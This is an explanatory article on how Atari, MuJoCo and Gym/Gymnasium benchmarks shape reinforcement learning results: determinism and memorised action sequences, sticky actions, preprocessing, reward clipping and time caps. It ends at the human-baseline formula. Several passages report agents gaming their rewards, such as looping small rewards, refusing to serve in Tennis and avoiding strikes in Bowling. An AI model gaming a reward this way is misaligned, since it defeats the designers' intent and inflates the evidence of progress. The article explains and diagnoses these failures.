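# What Atari, MuJoCo, Procgen and Gym taught about building robust reinforcement learning environments

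## What reinforcement learning environment suites are and how they are used

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to make a sequence of decisions by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. The environment is a program that takes the agent's action and returns an observation and a reward. An environment suite gives many environments the same interface, so that the same learning code runs on all of them and different groups can compare scores. Between 2012 and about 2022, a large part of the field's published experiments used a small number of suites, chiefly Atari 2600 video games and simulated robots.

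High scores on these suites were sometimes misleading. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) describes a program named the Brute, which in 2015 beat the best learning method of its day on 45 of 55 Atari games. It stored joystick sequences that had scored well and replayed them, which it could do without looking at the screen. An agent learns whatever earns reward in its environment, whether or not the designers intended that behaviour. A flaw in the environment therefore distorts both what the agent learns and the score that researchers publish as evidence of progress.

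### The loop and the return

At time step $t$, the environment is in state $S_t$. The agent picks an action $A_t$, and the environment moves to a new state $S_{t+1}$ and returns a reward $R_{t+1}$. If the probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state and action, the system is a Markov decision process. Often the agent sees less than the full state. A single frame of a video game can show where a ball is but not which way it is moving, so many Atari agents receive several recent frames stacked together. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, usually a neural network. An episode is one run of a task from start to end.

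Most agents learn to maximise the discounted return, the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t = \sum_{i > t} \gamma^{\,i-t-1} R_i$$

The sum runs over every later step $i$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives 100 steps after the next one keeps about 37% of its value at $\gamma = 0.99$ and almost none at $\gamma = 0.9$. The agent cannot know its return in advance, so many algorithms estimate it by learning an action value, $q_\pi(s,a)$, the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following policy $\pi$.

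Agents are often trained to maximise a different quantity from the one researchers report. On Atari, researchers report the undiscounted sum of rewards over an episode, but the standard set-up trains agents on discounted rewards as a proxy. Machado and colleagues note that agents trained this way generally reach higher undiscounted scores, and that discounting gives an agent no reason to put off scoring.

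*From Pixels to Digital Agents* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2026), which draws on more than 2,000 publications, divides what is usually called the environment into two parts, the dynamics and the task. The dynamics comprise the states, the actions and the rule for moving between states. The task comprises the reward function, the distribution of starting states, the discount factor and the horizon at which an episode ends. One maze can host several tasks, such as finding the exit or patrolling the corridors. The division helps in tracing faults, because a bug in simulated physics belongs to the dynamics and a badly chosen reward belongs to the task, and the two need different repairs. The paper also describes a shift from physical simulators towards environments for language models. The same division applies to these, though the actions are pieces of text and the dynamics may be those of a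 graphical interface or a software tool.

### Training in an environment and being measured in it

Researchers use an environment both to train an agent and to measure its performance. Supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples, uses separate data for training and measurement, and contestants are scored on a test set whose answers they never see. Brockman, Cheung and colleagues (2016), who introduced a widely used toolkit in *OpenAI Gym*, pointed out that reinforcement learning had no ready equivalent. To measure generalisation, an organiser would have to run every contestant's code on a collection of unseen environments, which would take a great deal of computation. Researchers usually trained an agent on one game, such as Pong, and reported its score on the same game.

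Such a score shows how well the agent does in the environment it trained in. It also depends on how much training the agent had, which is why Brockman and colleagues wanted researchers to look at sample complexity (the amount of experience needed to reach a given level) as well as final performance. Anyone with enough computers can raise final performance. On Atari, the customary training budget became 200 million frames, or about 38 days of real-time play.

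### From Atari to Gymnasium

*The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) connects learning programs to an emulator of the Atari 2600, a home console of the late 1970s. The observation is the screen image, the actions are joystick and button inputs, and the reward at each step is the change in the game's score. An episode starts from the game's initial configuration and ends at a natural endpoint, often the loss of the last life. A program can also save the emulator's state and restore it later, which suits algorithms that plan by trying different action sequences from the same state.

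The main attraction of Atari games was that an independent party had developed them, which left them "free of experimenter's bias", according to Machado and colleagues. A researcher who invents both an algorithm and its test can unintentionally tailor the test to the algorithm. The people who programmed Atari cartridges had no learning algorithm to favour. Machado and colleagues also credit the games with being challenging for people and varied. For example, rewards are rare in Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall, while in Skiing it is hard to work out which earlier action earned which reward. According to *OCAtari* (2023), Atari games had become the most common environments for testing reinforcement learning algorithms.

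Using games written by outsiders keeps researchers from tailoring them to their own methods, but it protects against little else. The programmers wrote for human players and had no reason to ask whether an algorithm could exploit the scoring, or whether the same moves would always produce the same game. Bellemare and colleagues also chose their algorithms' settings on five games and then ran the agents on 50 others. This stops a researcher from tuning a method to the test games, but it doesn't show whether a trained policy works in situations it wasn't trained on, since the agent still learns each of the 50 games from scratch. Later groups applied the split inconsistently, and Machado and colleagues found that some tuned settings separately for each game.

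MuJoCo, which Emanuel Todorov, Tom Erez and Yuval Tassa presented in 2012, is a physics engine for fast and accurate robot simulation. It only computes how bodies move and collide, so somebody has to add a goal. In locomotion tasks such as Ant and Humanoid, the observation is a list of numbers describing the robot's body, the action sets the forces at its joints, and the reward is a sum of terms. A typical sum rewards forward speed, adds a bonus for each step on which the robot stays "healthy" (its body within a permitted range of heights, for instance), and subtracts a penalty for large actions. Researchers wrote those terms and chose their weights, so the MuJoCo tasks lack the independence that made Atari attractive.

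The MuJoCo robot tasks became standard. The Farama Foundation, the nonprofit that now maintains them, says hundreds if not thousands of academic papers have used them. It also acknowledges that the robot models date from about 2012 and do not resemble real machines, and that current algorithms can solve even the most complex of the tasks. A high score on these tasks provides evidence about a learning algorithm but almost none about robotics.

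OpenAI Gym, released in 2016, put Atari games, MuJoCo robots, board games and small textbook problems behind a common interface with two main functions, `reset` and `step`. Its designers standardised the environment but not the agent, so that people could write learning code however they liked. Each environment's name ended in a version number, as in CartPole-v0, the first version of a task about balancing a pole on a cart. Brockman and colleagues promised to raise this number whenever an environment changed, because scores from before and after a change are not comparable.

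Gym became widely used, but OpenAI devoted few resources to it after its release. By late 2020 nobody was maintaining it, and in early 2021 OpenAI gave control to the volunteers who later set up the Farama Foundation (Farama Foundation, 2022). Neglected open-source software is normally rescued by someone copying the code and continuing to develop it, but this works badly for a benchmark because results are comparable only if everyone runs the same version. In October 2022 the foundation therefore announced one official successor, Gymnasium, which existing projects could adopt by changing a single import line. Version 1.0 followed in October 2024. Gymnasium still uses version suffixes, and an April 2026 release raised the Taxi task to v4 because its rain option had not behaved as documented (Farama Foundation, *Gymnasium Release Notes*, 2026).

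In Gymnasium, a full episode takes a few lines of Python:

```python
env = gym.make("CartPole-v1")
obs, info = env.reset(seed=7)
score, over = 0, False
while not over:
    action = policy(obs)
    obs, reward, terminated, truncated, info = env.step(action)
    score += reward
    over = terminated or truncated
```

`reset` puts the environment in a starting state and returns the first observation. `step` carries out one action and is the only call that advances the simulation. The seed fixes the random numbers the environment draws. `score` is the undiscounted total reward that researchers usually report.

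The two flags for the end of an episode replaced a single one, `done`, in version 0.26 of Gym. Termination is an end that belongs to the task, such as the pole falling over. Truncation is a cut-off from outside, such as a time limit. Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Gymnasium*, explain why learning code needs to know which one occurred. Suppose that the agent's estimate of the return from the last state $s'$ is $V(s')$, and the last reward is $r$. The value that the agent should learn for its last move is

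$$\text{target} = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the episode terminated} \\ r + \gamma V(s') & \text{if it was truncated} \end{cases}$$

After termination there is no more reward to collect, whereas a truncated episode could have yielded more if time had not run out. Towers and colleagues give the example of a race over a fixed number of laps. If crossing the line terminates the episode, the best policy may cross it on a course that would lead to a crash a moment later, because the episode ends before the crash. If crossing the line only truncates the episode, the agent learns to drive as though the race continued, so it finishes more slowly and more safely. Changing this one flag therefore changes which behaviour is best, even though the track and the reward stay the same.

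Gymnasium sets its time limits with a wrapper, which is code around an environment that changes its observations, actions, rewards or episode endings. Other wrappers convert colour images to greyscale or clip rewards to a narrow range. Wrappers are convenient, but two papers can name the same environment and use different wrappers, so their agents train on different problems.

### Four properties of a sound environment

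A high score is credible only if the reward matches the intended goal and the task requires the skill it was designed to test. Other researchers must also be able to reproduce the result, and the agent must succeed on variations of the task.

Designers want a certain behaviour but can only reward something that a program can compute. When the reward doesn't match the behaviour they want, an agent can get a high reward in a way that defeats the designer's intention, which is called reward hacking. Machado and colleagues warn that in some Atari games an agent can maximise its score by repeatedly collecting small rewards in a loop while neglecting what human players would consider the main goal. Bellemare and colleagues had earlier seen a related problem in Tennis, where an agent avoided losing points by not serving.

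The Brute's case is different, because its points were real and the reward was sound. The mistake was assuming that a player needs to see the game to score in it. An open-loop policy plays a fixed sequence of actions and ignores its observations, while a closed-loop policy reacts to them. If an open-loop policy does well, the task does not require perception. A shortcut is a subtler failure of the same kind. It is a cue that predicts reward in training but is not what the task is about. For example, if every exit in a set of training mazes is beside a red wall, an agent that heads for red walls can't be distinguished by its training score from one that can find exits.

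Reproducing a result requires the same version of the environment, the same wrappers and settings, and some control over randomness. That control can conflict with the need for the agent to rely on perception. A deterministic environment, in which the same actions from the same start always give the same result, makes an experiment easy to repeat but also lets an agent memorise a sequence of moves. Unpredictable delays between the environment and the agent discourage memorising, but Machado and colleagues object that the results do not reproduce across different hardware. A designer who wants reproducible results without encouraging memorisation has to add randomness that a seed can control.

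The old habit of training and testing an agent on the same game did not show whether its skill carried over to variations. Luo and colleagues point to a growing literature in which agents with superhuman scores on one benchmark fail badly after small changes to the environment. Such an agent may have reacted to every frame and earned every point legitimately, yet learned only the particular levels, colours or physics it trained on. To find out, researchers have to change those features and run the agent again.

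## Atari: memorised action sequences and sticky actions

The Atari 2600 had no hardware source of randomness, so game programmers had to imitate one. *The Impact of Determinism on Learning Atari 2600 Games* (Hausknecht and Stone, 2015) describes how they did it. Many games generated numbers with a shift register, a routine that turns a starting value into a long sequence with no obvious pattern. The starting value was fixed in the cartridge, so the routine alone would have produced the same numbers every time the game was played. Programmers therefore advanced it once per frame, even during the title screen. Because people take varying amounts of time to start playing, the sequence had moved on by an unpredictable amount when play began. Other games used the player's own moves to add variation.

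These methods depend on a human player. A program that starts on the same frame and presses the same buttons every time will get the same "random" numbers. Resetting the console can leave different values in its memory and timers, but the Arcade Learning Environment removes these differences so that every episode of a game begins in the same state. A sequence of moves that scored 5,000 points once will therefore score 5,000 points every time.

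### How the Brute works

Machado and colleagues describe the Brute as an algorithm designed to exploit this determinism. It keeps a tree of the games it has played. Each node is a history, meaning the full sequence of actions, screens and rewards since the start of the episode, and has a branch for each action the Brute has tried there. Because the game is deterministic, the Brute needs to try a branch only once to learn where it leads. In a random environment, an algorithm would have to try it many times and average the results.

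After each episode, the Brute works backwards from the last move to the first and updates the value of each action it took:

$$\hat q(h,a) = r + \gamma \max_{b} \hat q(h',b)$$

Here $r$ is the reward for taking action $a$ after history $h$, and $h'$ is the resulting longer history. The experiments used $\gamma = 1$, so the value is the most points the Brute has collected from that branch onwards. Untried actions have a value of minus infinity. The estimate is therefore a lower bound on the best possible score, and in a deterministic game it never decreases.

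Suppose the Brute plays left, left, fire in its first episode and scores 30 points. In a later episode it plays left, then by chance right, then fire, and scores 50. Working backwards, it raises the value of the first left from 30 to 50 and records right as the best action to take next. The next episode begins left, right, fire.

The Brute finds such improvements by occasionally choosing an action at random. In the experiments the probability of doing so was

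$$\epsilon(h) = \frac{0.005}{\log(n(h)+2)}$$

where $n(h)$ is the number of times the Brute has been at that history. With natural logarithms this is about 0.7% on the first visit and 0.1% after 150 visits. A random choice often leads to a history that isn't in the tree. All actions there are equally unknown, so the Brute plays the rest of the episode at random. If the result is worse, the old sequence stands. If it is better, the new moves replace the end of the old sequence. Histories near the start of the game collect visits fastest, so the search gradually shifts to later parts of the game.

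The Brute's crude search can work because, as Machado and colleagues point out, individual actions have little effect in most Atari games, so it is more efficient to follow one promising line of play and vary it than to explore every possibility. The Brute starts each attempt from the beginning of an episode, so it doesn't need to save and restore emulator states. It stores the screens as part of each history, but in a deterministic game the actions determine the screens, so storing them adds no information.

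### What happened on five games

Machado and colleagues ran the Brute on the five games that Bellemare and colleagues had set aside for tuning, and compared it with two learning methods. DQN (deep Q-network), which DeepMind published in 2015, trains a neural network to estimate action values from the screen. Sarsa(λ) with Blob-PROST features ("Sarsa" below) estimates these values with a weighted sum of hand-designed features that describe the relative positions of coloured blobs.

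Each agent played for 50 million frames and chose an action every five frames. The scores are averages over the last 100 episodes of training, taken across 24 runs for the Brute and Sarsa and 5 runs for DQN. In the "sticky" columns, the emulator had a 25% chance at each frame of ignoring the agent's new action and repeating the previous one.

| Game | Brute | Brute, sticky | DQN | DQN, sticky | Sarsa | Sarsa, sticky |
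|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 | 4,173 | 3,411 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 | 2,098 | 1,851 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 | 32.1 | 31.8 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 | 1,340 | 1,204 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 | 723 | 583 |

In the deterministic games, the Brute scored about twice as much as DQN on Asterix and Space Invaders but lost to it on the other three. On Beam Rider it scored less than a quarter of DQN's total. On Freeway it hardly scored at all, probably because random moves seldom get the chicken across the road, which leaves nothing in the tree worth replaying. Two wins out of five is a much weaker record than the Brute's earlier 45 out of 55, but the earlier result came from a different evaluation protocol, so the two are not directly comparable.

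Sticky actions reduced the Brute's score by 96% on Asterix and 90% on Space Invaders. DQN's score fell 11% on Asterix and rose slightly on Seaquest and Space Invaders. Machado and colleagues conclude that the noise substantially affected only the Brute, but Sarsa's score also fell, by 18% on Asterix and 19% on Space Invaders. These drops are much smaller than the Brute's, but with 24 runs in each condition they are too large to be chance. The noise therefore made some games a little harder even for an agent that responds to the screen. When Machado and colleagues tested DQN and Sarsa on 60 games with sticky actions and compared the scores with published ones, they saw decreases only in Breakout, Gopher and Pong.

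The Brute was designed to memorise, but Hausknecht and Stone studied an agent that came to memorise through ordinary training. An evolutionary algorithm had bred neural networks to play deterministic Atari games, and the resulting agent, memorizing-NEAT, depended on fixed sequences of actions. Hausknecht and Stone compared it with randomized-NEAT, which had evolved on the same games with 0.5% of its actions chosen at random. Randomized-NEAT scored lower in undisturbed games, but memorizing-NEAT's performance fell drastically when they replaced as few as 0.5% of the actions at test time. They evaluated each agent once per game in each setting and pooled 61 games into a normalised score, so the overall pattern is better supported than the result for any one game.

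### How sticky actions work

Let $a_t$ be the action the agent requests at frame $t$ and $A_t$ the action the emulator carries out. With stickiness $\varsigma$,

$$A_t = \begin{cases} a_t & \text{with probability } 1-\varsigma \\ A_{t-1} & \text{with probability } \varsigma \end{cases}$$

Machado and colleagues set $\varsigma$ to 0.25. Now suppose that the agent switches from left to right and keeps requesting right. The emulator goes on moving left for exactly $k$ extra frames if the repeat happens $k$ times in a row and then does not happen. The probability is

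$$P(\text{delay} = k) = \varsigma^k (1-\varsigma)$$

At $\varsigma = 0.25$, the switch takes effect immediately 75% of the time, one frame late 18.8% of the time and two frames late 4.7% of the time. The average delay is $\varsigma/(1-\varsigma)$, a third of a frame, or about 6 milliseconds at 60 frames per second. The preprint of Machado and colleagues' paper gives the probability of a $k$-frame delay as $(1-\varsigma)^k\varsigma$ instead of $\varsigma^k(1-\varsigma)$. This must be a slip, because only 25% of switches would then be immediate, which contradicts the paper's definition.

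Sticky actions can disrupt a memorised sequence only where the action changes, because repeating the previous action has no effect when the next planned action is the same. A sequence with 10 changes runs exactly as planned with probability $0.75^{10}$, or 5.6%. With 100 changes, the probability is $0.75^{100}$, or about one in three trillion, and on average 25 of the changes come late.

A late move is not always harmful, so a replayed sequence can still score some points. Hausknecht and Stone also note that repeated actions have no effect on a policy that only ever selects one action. The Brute does badly for the additional reason that it records the screen after each action, so every different outcome starts a new branch of the tree. Machado and colleagues adapted the algorithm to estimate the probability of each outcome, but the chance of returning to a particular history shrinks exponentially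 with its length. A few seconds into the game, the Brute has usually reached a history it has never seen and has to play at random.

The mechanism needs only a short wrapper around the environment:

```python
class StickyActions(gym.Wrapper):
    def __init__(self, env, p=0.25):
        super().__init__(env)
        self.p = p

    def reset(self, **kwargs):
        self.last = 0  # do nothing
        return self.env.reset(**kwargs)

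    def step(self, action):
        if self.np_random.random() >= self.p:
            self.last = action
        return self.env.step(self.last)
```

Most Atari agents choose an action only every four or five frames, and the emulator holds it in between, which is called frame skipping. Sticky actions are meant to apply to individual frames, so this wrapper must sit underneath the frame skipping. With a skip of five, the chance that a new action fails to start within five frames is then $0.25^5$, about one in a thousand. If the wrapper sits on top instead, a quarter of all changes start at least five frames late, which is a far harsher disturbance at the same setting of 0.25.

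The wrapper uses the environment's seeded random numbers, so another researcher can reproduce a run. But calling `reset(seed=7)` before every episode would produce the same delays each time and make the game deterministic again. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) sets out evaluation rules that keep the same starting state and vary the seed.

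Sticky actions leave the agent slightly less informed, because the next state now depends on the last action the emulator executed, which the screen doesn't always reveal. Machado and colleagues accepted this but limited the missing information by making the executed action depend on the agent's choice and the previous executed action, and on nothing earlier.

### Other ways of adding randomness

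Researchers had already tried several other kinds of noise. Q\*bert is a good test of them. The player hops around a pyramid and can lose a life with one wrong hop at the edge, so badly designed noise can kill an agent that chose the right actions.

With a small probability, random action noise replaces the agent's chosen action with a random legal one. This closely resembles the random exploration most agents already use in training. It stops agents that rely on memorised action sequences, and memorizing-NEAT collapsed under it. In Q\*bert, however, a random action can make the agent jump off the pyramid, and the agent cannot prevent it.

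With sticky actions, the agent can reduce the risk of going over the edge by requesting the "do nothing" action while it is still in the air. The old action then carries it over only if it repeats on every remaining frame. If the agent makes the request four frames before landing, the probability of this is $0.25^4$, about 0.4%. A random delay is more dangerous because the emulator holds the old action until the delay ends, whatever the agent requests.

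Early versions of OpenAI Gym used random frame skipping, in which each action lasted two, three or four frames. This never overrides the agent's choice, but the agent can't respond to anything that happens while an action is running. It also forces every agent to use frame skipping, and because the game time between decisions varies at random, so does the discount on future rewards. New actions take effect immediately, which gives the agent perfect reaction time.

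A different approach varies only the start of the episode. The agent keeps full control on the Q\*bert ledge, but after the start the game is as deterministic as before, so an agent can still replay a perfectly timed sequence, including one that triggers a bug. The simplest version begins each episode with a random number of "do nothing" actions, known as no-ops. Hausknecht and Stone used between 0 and 499 of them, and memorizing-NEAT's score changed in every game except Pitfall, where it scored zero both times. Randomized-NEAT also did much worse, so they suspected that the method was too harsh.

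Machado and colleagues, however, write that methods like the Brute still perform well under no-ops. The two findings are compatible because Memorizing-NEAT had finished learning before it was tested from the new starting states, whereas the Brute can learn a separate sequence for each state if there are few enough of them and their first screens differ.

Researchers have also started episodes from positions that a human player had reached. This tests an agent in a wider range of situations, but the choice of positions can introduce bias, and the scores are hard to compare. For example, an agent can score 21 points in a full game of Pong, but not in an episode that starts late in the game.

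Some environments are unpredictable because the game keeps running while the agent computes its next move, as with Minecraft, StarCraft and physical robots. This makes results hard to reproduce, and Machado and colleagues note that the noise disappears when communication is fast enough. An agent on a faster computer would then face a deterministic game again.

Before Machado and colleagues settled on a standard, Hausknecht and Stone had compared no-ops, random actions and randomly repeated actions. They wanted noise that would hurt the performance of memorizing-NEAT but not randomized-NEAT, and randomly repeated actions came closest. Hausknecht also co-authored the later paper, so the two recommendations are not fully independent.

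### Arguments against sticky actions

Hausknecht and Stone themselves raised the objection that the noise is an artificial handicap, writing that randomness from outside the game "will necessarily degrade the performance of a learning agent". The Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications*, part of the documentation for the Arcade Learning Environment, partly answers this by reporting that the default of 0.25 was the highest value at which human play-testers could not detect any delay or lag. But people's reactions are much slower than the average delay of 6 milliseconds, so this doesn't show that the noise is harmless to a program that can time its actions to a single frame. The handicap to such a program is partly intended, because memorised sequences depend on frame-perfect timing.

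It is uncertain how much sticky actions handicap stronger agents. Toromanoff and colleagues retrained Rainbow, a successor to DQN that combines six improvements, under all the rules that Machado and colleagues recommend. On a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is the human world record, its median score was 2.61%, against 4.20% in the original publication. Besides adding sticky actions, the new rules withheld the signal that the player had lost a life and gave the agent all 18 joystick actions instead of only the useful ones, so the drop cannot be attributed to sticky actions alone.

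Others accept that a final test needs noise but see no reason to train with it. Go-Explore, an algorithm that reached record scores on Montezuma's Revenge, trained without noise, and its developers argued for having some benchmarks that add noise only in testing and others that add it in training too. Toromanoff and colleagues reply that training and testing conditions should match because that is closer to realistic tasks.

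The disagreement is about what a benchmark should measure. Noise at test time is enough to check whether the finished policy copes with disturbance, since a memorised sequence will fail the test however the agent acquired it. Noise-free training, however, removes the difficulty under study if the aim is to measure whether a method can learn in a world where nothing happens exactly the same way twice, as with a physical robot. The Farama Foundation draws a similar line, saying that the purpose of sticky actions was to separate research on finding good trajectories from research on robust controllers. Machado and colleagues recommend reporting the average score of the last training episodes, with no separate test phase, so under their protocol the noise has to be there during training.

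Hausknecht and Stone also asked whether an agent that memorises many deterministic games could count as general. A fixed action sequence may be a good solution to a deterministic game, but Machado and colleagues argue that the approach is unlikely to succeed outside the emulator, because in most problems of interest it is difficult or impossible to reproduce the same sequence of states. They care about Atari scores as evidence about other tasks, and a high score from memorisation provides very little such evidence.

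### Sticky actions in current software

The Arcade Learning Environment has used sticky actions by default since version 0.5.0, with a repeat probability of 0.25. In Gymnasium, the repeat probability depends on the environment name. The Farama Foundation's *Environments* page lists it as 0.25 for `ALE/Breakout-v5` and zero for `BreakoutNoFrameskip-v4`. Sticky actions were on in v0, off in v4 and on again in v5, so users can't infer the setting from the order of the version numbers.

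In version 0.11 of the software, the maintainers cut the list of registered Atari environments from 960 to 210, keeping two families: v5, because it follows the recommendations of Machado and colleagues, and NoFrameskip-v4, because it was the most popular. Like NoFrameskip-v4, EnvPool, a library that runs many environments in parallel, sets the repeat probability to zero by default. The popularity of a software version is only rough evidence about published papers, but it suggests that a good deal of Atari research still uses deterministic games, years after sticky actions became available.

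The Farama Foundation warns that a repeat probability of 0.25 can lower an agent's performance and asks researchers to check the setting before they compare training graphs.

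## Atari: preprocessing and evaluation settings that change the task

Sticky actions are one of about ten settings that researchers choose before an Atari agent starts to learn. Many of the others date from the first version of DQN, which Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues trained on seven games in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013). They wanted one network design and one group of settings to work on every game, and they and later researchers built a standard pipeline of wrappers for this purpose. Each step solved a practical problem but also changed the task.

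### From the console's screen to the network's input

The emulator produces 60 frames per second, so a frame skip of 4 leaves the agent 15 decisions per second. Running the emulator takes far less computation than running the network, so skipping frames let Mnih and colleagues' agent play roughly four times as many games in the same computing time. But the agent can't press a button for less than a fifteenth of a second or react to anything between its decisions. Machado and colleagues ask researchers to count the skipped frames when they report how much training data they used. A budget of 200 million frames is 50 million decisions at a skip of 4 and 40 million at a skip of 5.

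The lasers in Space Invaders blink, and with a frame skip of 4 the agent never saw them. Mnih and colleagues used a skip of 3 for that game, the only setting they varied between games. The lasers blink because of the console's hardware limits. Programmers drew some objects only on every other frame, and the phosphor on 1970s televisions faded slowly enough to hide the gaps.

Later pipelines keep the brighter value of each pixel from the last two frames. This restores blinking objects, but a bright moving object appears in two places, and a dark object moving across a bright background shrinks. The Arcade Learning Environment had its own remedy, averaging the colours of successive frames. According to the Farama Foundation's *ALE Release Notes* (2026), this averaging was turned off by default in June 2015, on again that October and off again in December 2017. The same learning code could therefore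 receive different images depending on which release was installed.

The pipeline then converts the image to greyscale and shrinks it to 84 × 84 pixels, which reduces it from 100,800 numbers (210 × 160 pixels with three colour values each) to 7,056. The result is square because the graphics-card code that Mnih and colleagues used in 2013 accepted only square inputs. Two objects that differ in colour but not in brightness look the same in greyscale. Toromanoff and colleagues used two image libraries for the shrinking step, on different computers, and found that the resized images differed slightly.

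Finally, the pipeline stacks the last four processed images to show motion. With a frame skip of 4, the oldest image is 12 frames old, so a network without its own memory has no information from more than a fifth of a second ago.

The following wrapper combines the skip, the pixel-wise maximum and reward clipping, which replaces each reward with its sign:

```python
class SkipMaxClip(gym.Wrapper):
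    def step(self, action):
        total, frames = 0.0, []
        for _ in range(4):
            obs, r, terminated, truncated, info = self.env.step(action)
            total += r
            frames.append(obs)
            if terminated or truncated:
                break
        screen = np.max(frames[-2:], axis=0)
        return screen, np.sign(total), terminated, truncated, info
```

### Frame skip and the agent's horizon

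Frame skipping also changes how far ahead the agent plans. Discounting applies per decision, and a common rule of thumb puts the effective horizon at $1/(1-\gamma)$ decisions. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a frame skip of 4,

$$\frac{1}{1-0.99} = 100 \text{ decisions} = 400 \text{ frames} \approx 6.7 \text{ seconds of play}$$

With a frame skip of 4 and a discount of $\gamma = 0.99$, an Atari agent makes 15 decisions per second and has an effective horizon of about 6.7 seconds. A reward 30 seconds away is 450 decisions away and is discounted to about 1% of its value. Without frame skipping, the same discount gives a horizon of only 1.7 seconds, and a researcher would have to raise $\gamma$ to about 0.9975 to restore the 6.7-second horizon.

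In River Raid, shooting a fuel container earns points at once, but collecting it lets the player fly for longer. Toromanoff and colleagues saw that agents never treat the fuel as a possible bonus and so die quickly. They attribute this to agents lacking a person's common knowledge of what fuel is for. A short horizon probably makes it worse, because most of the benefit of collecting fuel comes beyond that horizon.

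### Reward clipping

Typical reward sizes vary greatly between Atari games. Large rewards produce large errors and therefore large changes to the network, so a learning rate that suits one game can fail on another. During training, Mnih and colleagues replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1, and left zeros unchanged. They still measured performance by the real score.

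Suppose an agent has time to hit either three targets worth 10 points each or one target worth 200. The real scores are 30 and 200, but the clipped rewards are 3 and 1, so the agent learns to hit the three small targets and gives up 170 points. Clipping also makes losing 1 point as bad as losing 1,000. The wrapper above adds up the rewards from four frames before clipping, so two targets hit within one decision count as one.

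Toromanoff and colleagues report that in Bowling, their agents learned to avoid strikes and spares because of clipping. A perfect run of strikes gives a single reward of 300, which clipping reduces to 1, while knocking the pins down one at a time gives many rewards of 1. They suspect that clipping also contributes to a failure in Kangaroo, where the agent collects easy rewards on the first level and never tries to reach the next, since moving up a level may give a larger reward but clipping would make it equal to any other.

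Mnih and colleagues acknowledged this drawback when they introduced clipping, writing that the agent "cannot differentiate between rewards of different magnitude". Early Atari agents instead divided every reward by the size of the first non-zero one, which keeps the proportions but assumes that the first reward is typical. Toromanoff and colleagues recommend learning a compressed version of the values that can be converted back, or rescaling the values during training.

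### Lost lives and unused buttons

In many games the player has several lives. If an episode ends only when the last one is gone, an agent can struggle to learn that dying is bad, because play soon resumes and the expected future reward barely changes. DeepMind's 2015 version of DQN therefore ended each training episode at the first lost life. The learning target for a fatal move then contains no future reward, so the agent treats every life as its last and can't learn to give up a spare life for a large bonus, even when that is the best move in the full game.

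Machado and colleagues recommend ending episodes only when the game is over. They object that the life-loss signal is game-specific information, and they cite a 2016 finding that using it can make performance worse. *Atari Wrappers*, a documentation page for the popular learning-algorithm library Stable-Baselines3, says instead that ending episodes at a lost life "helps value estimation". It also warns that calling `reset` on the wrapped environment after a lost life performs one "do nothing" step and continues the same game. A researcher who tests an agent through the wrapper can therefore mistake the score of one life for the score of a whole game.

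The change also affects games that stay frozen until the player presses a button. The Farama Foundation lists eight, and six of them, including Breakout and Tennis, freeze again after each lost life. Many pipelines press the button automatically at every reset, which covers each lost life only if losing a life ends the episode. Otherwise, the agent has to learn to press it. Toromanoff and colleagues saw agents get stuck for long periods and fill their stored experience with useless frozen screens, but they still think a general agent should learn to press the button.

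The joystick has nine positions, counting the centre, and each can be combined with the fire button, which gives 18 actions. Many are useless in a given game, so researchers usually offer the agent a reduced set, which speeds up learning. This gives the agent knowledge about the game that a general agent would have to discover. For some games, the reduced set also differs between versions of the software. Toromanoff and colleagues attribute one failure to reproduce published Breakout scores to this difference. The December 2017 release of the Arcade Learning Environment corrected the reduced set for Pong.

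Even the full action set restricts some games. Breakout was designed for a rotating paddle control, but the discrete actions could only move the paddle at full strength. A September 2024 release added continuous actions that can move it with less force.

### The time cap and an impossible score

A time cap truncates an episode after a fixed number of frames. The first Atari benchmark needed one for a few games that might never end, such as Tennis when the agent never serves. Later papers used 18,000 frames (5 minutes) or 108,000 frames (30 minutes). In Atlantis and Enduro a good agent never dies, so Toromanoff and colleagues point out that its score will be about six times higher under the longer cap. They also note that three leading methods reported almost identical scores on Atlantis and Video Pinball, because all three had collected about as many points as was possible in 30 minutes.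 As agents improve, the cap makes more games useless for comparing them.

The highest published Atlantis score was 2,311,815, reported in 2017 for Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used learning algorithm. Toromanoff and colleagues judged this almost certainly wrong because nobody could score that much in 30 minutes. An experiment in *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations* (2025) suggests a possible cause. The original PPO code used a version of Gym whose default cap on episode length was longer than 108,000 frames, or 30 minutes of play. Under that default, PPO averaged 2,088,141 points over five training runs, compared with 848,218 when the cap was set to 108,000 frames. At the rate of the capped runs, 2.3 million points would take about 82 minutes, so the published agent had probably played for much longer than 30 minutes.

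The shorter cap raised the score in two other games, from −14.2 to −3.9 in Tennis and from −13.4 to −3.0 in Double Dunk. A losing agent has less time to lose points, but the cap also applied in training and may have changed what the agents learned.

Toromanoff and colleagues argue for removing the cap, partly because human records took hours of play, but removing it exposed bugs. In BattleZone, the emulator consistently reached a state where more than 20 hours of random actions neither earned a reward nor ended the game. This happened less often in Yars' Revenge. One such episode can ruin a whole training run. In Asterix, Video Pinball and Defender, the emulator returned a reward of about −1,000,000 when the score passed a million, because the score counter had rolled over to zero. A nearly perfect Asterix agent could therefore finish with any score between zero and a million, and a weaker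 agent could appear to beat it. Reward clipping reduces the penalty the learner receives to −1 but doesn't correct the published score.

### The human baseline

Researchers usually summarise Atari results by placing each score on a scale that runs from random play to a human player:

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{agent} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}}$$

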